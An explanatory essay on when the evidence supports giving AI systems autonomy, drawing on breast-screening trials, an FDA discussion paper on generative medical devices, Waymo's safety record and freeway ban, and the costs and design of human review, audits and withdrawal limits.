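In deferral, a system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person, instead of showing the person every answer. The person judges those cases without seeing the system's answer, so they don't have to choose between it and their own judgment.

Suppose that a system is sure about 700 of 1,000 cases and unsure about 300. People get 90% of the first group right and 80% of the second. The table shows what happens if people take the 300 unsure cases:

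| System's accuracy when sure / unsure | People alone | AI alone | With deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% / 65% | 87.0% | 88.1% | 92.6% |
| 90% / 65% | 87.0% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| 88% / 88% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

In the first row, the system is right on 686 of the cases it keeps and people are right on 240 of those they receive, for a total of 926. Deferral does better than either alone because each side gets the cases it judges better than the other. In the second row, the system is often wrong when its confidence is high, and deferral only matches people working alone, though it saves them 70% of the work. In the last row, the system's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Deferral does worse than either alone because people receive cases that are hard for them but no harder for the system than the ones it keeps.

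Deferral therefore requires the system to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, or it will refer the wrong cases to people. Its confidence should also be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 98% confidence are right about 98% of the time. Otherwise nobody can tell from the confidence how many errors remain among the cases that no person sees. Testers should check both properties on cases from where the system will be used, because a system can report the same confidence on unfamiliar cases while making more errors.

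They also need to know people's accuracy on the cases that the system hands over. In the example, people average 87% overall but only 80% on those cases, so using the average would overestimate their correct answers by 21. The MASAI trial was more cautious and never left a mammogram to the AI alone.

### Replacement or teamwork

Emanuel and Baker-Butler (2026) predict, in the title of an opinion article for the medical news site STAT, that *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*. For written cases, this may already have happened. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than unassisted physicians, while assisted physicians scored only two points higher, and current models are much better. The 2024 meta-analysis also found that when AI alone outperformed people alone, the two together did worse on average than the AI alone. The prediction is harder to judge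 for real patients, who may leave out a symptom or need an examination. Doctors can also have information the system lacks, such as the clinical history in the radiology experiment. Still, the prediction is quite likely to come true because it covers only "some" tasks.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that researchers should change what they measure, because benchmarks influence what developers build. A benchmark that compares AI alone with people alone rewards systems that replace people, and gives no credit for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or helping a person learn. The paper also cites earlier work showing that a more accurate system can be a worse teammate if people find its errors harder to predict.

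This is compatible with the prediction, since physicians could do worse than autonomous AI at some tasks partly because developers have put so little effort into systems that work well with them. The argument is weaker for tasks on which a system is already far ahead, because the person may have little to add even if the system works very well with people. A benchmark for teamwork would also have to report the score for AI alone. Otherwise, it could reward a system for helping people even when the two together do the job worse than the system would alone.

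Kulveit and colleagues propose keeping tests of AI alone as a cheap first screen and saving trials with real participants mainly for systems close to use. Their proposed first benchmark would use real software problems and compare four arms: people alone, AI alone, people and AI working together in real time, and people and AI taking turns. It would also test people without AI before and after the assisted sessions. Otherwise, a team could appear to be gaining on people alone when the people had only become worse at working by themselves.

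## Deciding how much autonomy the evidence supports

Hospitals let a qualified doctor make many decisions without a colleague checking each one. If an AI system makes no more mistakes than that doctor, it can seem inconsistent to insist that a person check the system's decisions. The argument runs:

1. We trust these people to decide such cases alone.
2. The system errs no more often than they do.
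3. So we should trust the system to decide such cases alone.

A parity test can support only the claim about error rates, and the claim about trust is sometimes false. Breast screening programs across Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, so matching one radiologist justifies giving a system at most one of the two places. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a simulation in which Google's mammography AI replaced the second reader in Britain's National Health Service. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%.

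### What the argument leaves out

Even where people work alone, equal error rates aren't enough to show that the system can too. The cases it handles also have to be like those in the test, and its mistakes have to be about as harmful as people's and no more concentrated. Others have to be as likely to notice and undo its mistakes as they are people's, and somebody has to be accountable for the ones that remain.

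The Google study shows how new cases can differ from past ones. On 115,973 past mammograms, the AI had a hit rate of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each one. Both figures are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers found later. The AI's false-alarm rate was 5.7%, compared with 4.8% for the radiologists, which was within the five-point margin. The researchers then ran the system silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites and found a distribution shift. The system needed a new threshold, so a hospital that had gone straight from the first result to autonomy would have used the wrong threshold.

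Every copy of a system shares the same weaknesses, so noticing mistakes quickly matters even more than it does with people. Suppose a person and a system each make 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases. Colleagues see some of the person's cases later and correct 40 of the mistakes in time. Nobody looks at the system's cases, and only 10 of its mistakes are found and corrected. A parity test would score the two the same, but the person leaves 60 uncorrected mistakes and the system leaves 90.

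Some mistakes are also easier to notice than others. A false alarm in screening usually comes to light within weeks, because the woman returns for more tests, but a missed cancer can stay hidden until it causes symptoms. Systems that clear mammograms without review therefore act alone where errors are hardest to notice, and good results among the women they flag can't show how many cancers they miss.

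Being answerable means having to explain a decision, compensate for harm and fix what went wrong. A program can't do these things, but the person who does them doesn't need to have looked at the case. A laboratory can answer for its automated blood tests even though nobody checks each result. Someone must have this duty, however, and in medicine it is often unclear who. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening". She also thinks hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. If a system slowly gets worse, the vendor and the hospital could each blame the other.

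### Replies in favor of autonomy

People don't always meet these conditions either. A doctor alone on a night shift has no colleague to notice a mistake, and many patients never learn that a diagnosis was wrong. Human drivers can be drunk, drowsy or distracted. A system's actual record should be compared with what happens now, including the mistakes that nobody catches. It would be unfair to hold the system to an ideal that the people it would replace don't meet.

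Review also takes time from other work. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, radiologists in Norway's breast screening program spent 1,177 working days (6.5 person-years) on 247,122 examinations in 2024, or about two minutes per examination. Review costs money, and it can also lead to deaths if it delays biopsies for women with lumps. But the Norwegian figures suggest that dropping it would bring only a modest gain. Reading took up only 9% of the radiologists' working time, so cutting it by two thirds would free the equivalent of about four full-time radiologists nationwide. The gain could be larger where a program has too few radiologists to read its scans on time.

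The case for autonomy is strongest for patients who have no expert. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It works in primary care, and no clinician interprets the result, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people with diabetes have the eye disease. A specialist would find 95% of the cases they examined, but only 30% of patients ever see one, so about 29 of the 100 would get a diagnosis. A system at the family doctor's office would find only 85% of cases but reach everyone, so 85 would get a diagnosis. The system would fail a parity test against the specialist but still find almost three times as many cases. For most of these patients, it should be compared with no examination, because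 they would never see a specialist.

This reply doesn't apply to a hospital with specialists on site. The patients the system flags also need someone to confirm the diagnosis and treat them, so the system helps less if there is nobody to send them to.

### When review pays for itself

Suppose that a system decides 100,000 cases a year and gets 1% of them wrong. Each error costs $2,000 on average, and having a person review a case costs $5. (The Norwegian radiologists' reading would also cost about $5 per examination if a radiologist cost $200,000 a year.) The 1,000 errors cost $2 million, and reviewing every case costs $500,000, so review pays only if it catches more than a quarter of the errors. In general, it pays when:

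share of errors caught > cost of reviewing a case / (error rate × cost of an error)

Here the right-hand side is 5/(0.01 × 2,000), or 25%. Over-reliance could easily keep reviewers below that. If they catch 15% of the errors, they prevent $300,000 of harm at a cost of $500,000, a net loss of $200,000 a year.

The human error rate doesn't appear in this formula. A system could make half as many mistakes as people and still be worth reviewing, if reviewers catch many of the rest. Review could also add nothing, even when a system makes more mistakes than people, if reviewers accept whatever it proposes. A parity result helps decide whether the system should do the work at all, but whether to review its work depends on what reviewers catch.

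Now add a 5% chance each year of a systematic failure, such as a faulty software update, that causes 10,000 extra errors. Review would stop it. Without review, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10,000 × $2,000, or $1 million a year, so the decision changes:

| | Cost of checking | Ordinary errors | Systematic failure (yearly average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
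| Review of every case, catching 15% | $0.5 million | $1.7 million | $0 | $2.2 million |
| Careful audit of 2% of cases | $0.05 million | $2.0 million | $0.08 million | $2.1 million |

Review now saves $800,000 a year on average, and it would pay at any yearly chance of failure above 1%. But in 19 years out of 20, managers would see only the $200,000 loss, and they might well cancel the review. A test before launch can't rule out a 5% yearly chance of failure, because that would take about 60 years without one, by the 3/n bound on unseen errors with n counting years instead of cases.

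The assumption that review would stop the failure needs checking too. Reviewers who catch 15% of errors would find about 150 in a normal year. If they caught the same share during the failure, they would find errors at 11 times the usual rate and should soon notice the problem. They might miss it if the new errors looked convincing or if they had stopped reading carefully.

The last row of the table shows the effect of using random audits to catch a systematic failure, instead of reviewing every case. Auditors check 2,000 random cases a year at $25 each and discover the failure after four weeks, by which time it has caused about 770 errors. This costs slightly less overall than full review. Full review would be cheaper if reviewers caught more than about a fifth of the ordinary errors, or if the failure did all its damage in a day, before an audit could find it.

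In these totals, a dollar of harm to a patient counts the same as a dollar saved by a hospital. Someone who gives harm to patients more weight can assign a higher cost to each error. At $4,000 per error, review would pay for itself with a catch rate of 12.5%, even without the systematic failure.

### Clearing mammograms without a radiologist in Córdoba

Autonomy would be useful in screening programs because nearly all mammograms are normal. In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy in which radiologists would read only about a third. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026.

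The trial included 31,301 women. As in MASAI, the AI system was Transpara, with its scores from 1 to 10. Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, explains that scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal with no radiologist involved, while two radiologists read each examination that scored 8 to 10, with the AI's support. The comparison was with two radiologists reading every examination without AI. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the results:

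| | Standard double reading | Partly autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Change in radiologists' workload | – | −63.6% |

For every 1,000 women, the AI strategy found one more cancer and recalled seven more women, so six of the extra recalls were false alarms. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%, so the strategy found more cancers mainly by recalling more women. Anyone who considers a missed cancer worse than six needless recalls would prefer the AI strategy on these figures.

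The result also depended on the type of scan. On ordinary digital mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 women and recall by 1.3 percentage points. On tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, both stayed about the same.

The trial used a paired design, in which each examination went through both strategies, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara. The detection rates imply about 197 cancers under standard reading and 228 under the AI strategy. If these had come from two separate groups of 31,301 women, the gap of 31 could easily have been due to chance (p would be about 0.13). With pairing, p was below 0.001.

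Because of this design, radiologists read every mammogram as part of the standard strategy. The trial could therefore count the cancers that radiologists found but the AI would have cleared, without relying on the AI alone to screen any woman. Cancers that both strategies missed would be discovered only later.

The extra cancers can't have come from the autonomous part of the strategy, which saves work by clearing scans unread but never finds a cancer. The gain must have come from the third of examinations that radiologists read with the AI's help, and it may have hidden a small loss among the rest. A hospital considering this strategy should ask how many cancers standard reading found in examinations scored 1 to 7. It should also compare the strategy with one in which radiologists read every examination with the AI's help.

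The baseline also matters. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study from the same program, reports that Córdoba recalls a woman if either radiologist wants to, with no discussion to settle disagreements. A program that settles disagreements through discussion would have a different baseline recall rate, so the AI strategy might compare differently there.

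Elías-Cabot and colleagues don't think the result alone justifies autonomy. They think any program needs automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance before it adopts the strategy, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

### Vara's European certificate

On September 2, the Berlin firm Vara (2026) announced that its software had received CE certification for "autonomous triage" in organized breast screening. The software can report clearly normal examinations without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads each of the rest. The certification allows Vara to sell the software in Europe as a Class IIb device, the second-highest risk class for medical devices in the European Union.

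Vara's release is a primary source for the certificate's class and scope, but it is the company's own account. Only a notified body, an organization that assesses devices under EU rules, can issue such a certificate, and The Next Web notes that Vara hasn't said which one did. The certificate doesn't require anyone to use the software this way. National screening guidelines govern that use, and some forbid it.

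The main published evidence, which Vara cites, is PRAIM, a German study of AI-supported double reading in 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI's support and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. PRAIM is good evidence that the software is useful to radiologists, but because it didn't test the software on its own, it is much weaker evidence about what the software would miss without them.

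Vara attributes the certification less to the AI model than to a monitoring system around it. It tracks changes in mammography equipment, cancer detection and recall at each site, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if the figures move outside set limits. The company presents this as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require for such devices from August 2028. But the monitoring checks the AI's overall performance, so it may never correct the report of a particular woman whose cancer the AI missed.

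### The FDA's idea of a competence test

US regulators are considering similar questions for generative AI, which writes free text instead of choosing from fixed answers. In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy, and asked for comments. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but, according to a government spokesperson, none that uses generative AI.

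The FDA's discussion paper ranks the risk of a device's function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A function may provide information, steer someone toward an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. In examples from the paper given in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), independently prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below independently starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though it is only information. Under this scheme, two equally accurate systems could need very different evidence.

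No one can test a generative device on every possible input, just as no one can test a doctor on every possible case. The FDA therefore suggests borrowing from how doctors qualify. A device would first take the equivalent of a board exam, which would test its medical knowledge and whether it recognizes emergencies, stays within its role, admits uncertainty and gives consistent answers when someone rewords a question. A device couldn't pass just by being cautious, because sending every patient to the emergency department would count against it.

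The developer would then confirm the device's performance in more realistic conditions. The tests could range from a study of past patient records, to a silent run, to sessions with actors who play patients, to a trial with real patients. Riskier devices would need stronger confirmation.

Exams are probably a less reliable guide for AI than for doctors. Someone who passes a medical exam can usually do many things it doesn't cover, such as noticing that a test result must belong to another patient. An AI system can pass the same exam without these abilities because it learned differently. It helps to test escalation and uncertainty directly. The second stage also helps, and its role is similar to that of a young doctor's supervised practice. But a medical license also makes a doctor answerable to patients and a licensing board. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating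 GenAI medical devices* (2026) points out that comparing a system with an average clinician leaves liability for harm unclear.

The paper suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The FDA also asks whether the clinicians should be generalists or specialists, and says the intended use could determine whether to test the device alone or with a clinician.

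*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises the idea that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them. Monitoring can find failures that no earlier test would reveal, but only after they have affected some patients. The trade seems reasonable for mistakes that a doctor can correct at the next visit, and much less so for a wrongly treated stroke.

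The FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle how much evidence would be enough. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't specify how much scrutiny to expect at each level of risk.

### Waymo's safety record and the freeway closures

Driverless taxis already act without anyone approving each decision. According to figures from Waymo, the largest US operator, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

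An independent study gives similar results. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by US car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The cars had 64 crashes of that second kind, and human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than people's, but the sample was small.

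On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says nobody was hurt and there was no collision.

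The safety record and the ban are compatible, because an average over 270 million miles barely changes when a few cars enter a closed road and hit nothing, even if the same mistake could kill a road worker. Three cars made that mistake at the same closure, which suggests a shared weakness in the software. Waymo had already suspended freeway rides and made corrections after similar incidents in May, and had gradually brought the rides back from late July. The repetition is the best argument for the ban, because it shows that the corrections hadn't worked.

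The ban may also put some passengers in more dangerous cars, if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too. The overall crash figures can't show whether they are safer on freeways, because the figures combine freeways with city streets. IIHS's data also end before November 2025, when Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that matching human drivers is only a starting point, and that for robotaxis to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". Waymo may already meet that standard on average, since an 82% cut makes injury crashes between five and six times rarer and a 95% cut makes serious ones 20 times rarer. But the regulators want Waymo to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, and more miles on ordinary roads wouldn't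 show that.

California withdrew autonomy only where the failures had occurred. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets, and the company is testing them on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

### Granting autonomy in stages

Hospitals and companies can also grant autonomy step by step, starting with a silent run on live cases. The run in Google's study was long enough to reveal that the threshold was wrong, but checking for missed cancers takes longer. If a silent run includes 60 cancers and the system would have cleared none of them, it probably clears fewer than 5% of cancers overall. At seven cancers per 1,000 women, finding 60 takes about 8,600 examinations, and cancers that the radiologists also missed may not appear for years.

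The system can then act alone on a small, low-risk subset of cases. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a 2019 study of 2,652 examinations with an earlier AI system, shows why the subset should start small. Letting the system clear examinations it scored 1 or 2 would have cut radiologists' workload by 17% and left 1% of the cancers unread. Extending this to scores up to 5 would have cut the workload by 47% and left 7% of the cancers unread. The extension would have saved only five percentage points of work for each additional 1% of cancers left unread, compared with 17 in the first step. The people responsible should decide beforehand at what point the reduction in work no longer justifies leaving more cancers unread.

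Cancer is so rare that a high success rate among cleared cases means little. It is more useful to count the cancers per 1,000 cleared women and compare that number with the seven expected if women were cleared at random.

Once nobody reads the cleared cases, people need to audit a random sample of them, ideally mixed into their ordinary work so that they don't know which cases the system has cleared. These audits work well only when errors are fairly common. Suppose a program clears 70,000 mammograms a year and audits 2% of them. If the 1,400 audited mammograms include no cancers, that shows only that the rate of missed cancers is probably below 2.1 per 1,000. The audit would probably not detect a doubling of that rate from 0.5 to 1 per 1,000.

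To find rare errors, the program therefore has to audit more of the cases near the cut-off, where misses are more likely, and match its records with cancers that doctors diagnose later. It should also watch for signs of trouble that appear sooner. If the share of mammograms that the system clears jumps from 60% to 75% after a hospital installs a new scanner, someone can investigate the same week.

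A hospital should put its limits for withdrawing autonomy in writing before launch, because once it depends on the system, staff may be tempted to explain away a bad month. For example, if audits normally find three errors a month, the hospital might return all cases to human review when an audit finds eight or more. If the error rate stays the same, this will happen by chance about once in seven years. If the error rate triples, the first month's audit has about a two-thirds chance of triggering the review. A limit of five would catch problems sooner but give a false alarm about every five months. Some errors, such as marking a scan with an obvious tumor as clear, should lead to withdrawal after a single case.

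A named person should have the authority to switch the system off without first persuading the vendor or the finance department. A new version of the software should go back to a silent run, because good results with the old version may not carry over.

A hospital can withdraw an AI system's autonomy only if people are available to take the work back. If it has cut the staff who read scans by two thirds, or if they have lost practice with ordinary scans, returning every case to them would create a long queue, and managers would be under pressure to leave the system running. The hospital should include the cost of keeping enough trained readers when it first decides how much autonomy to grant, even though this reduces the savings from autonomy.
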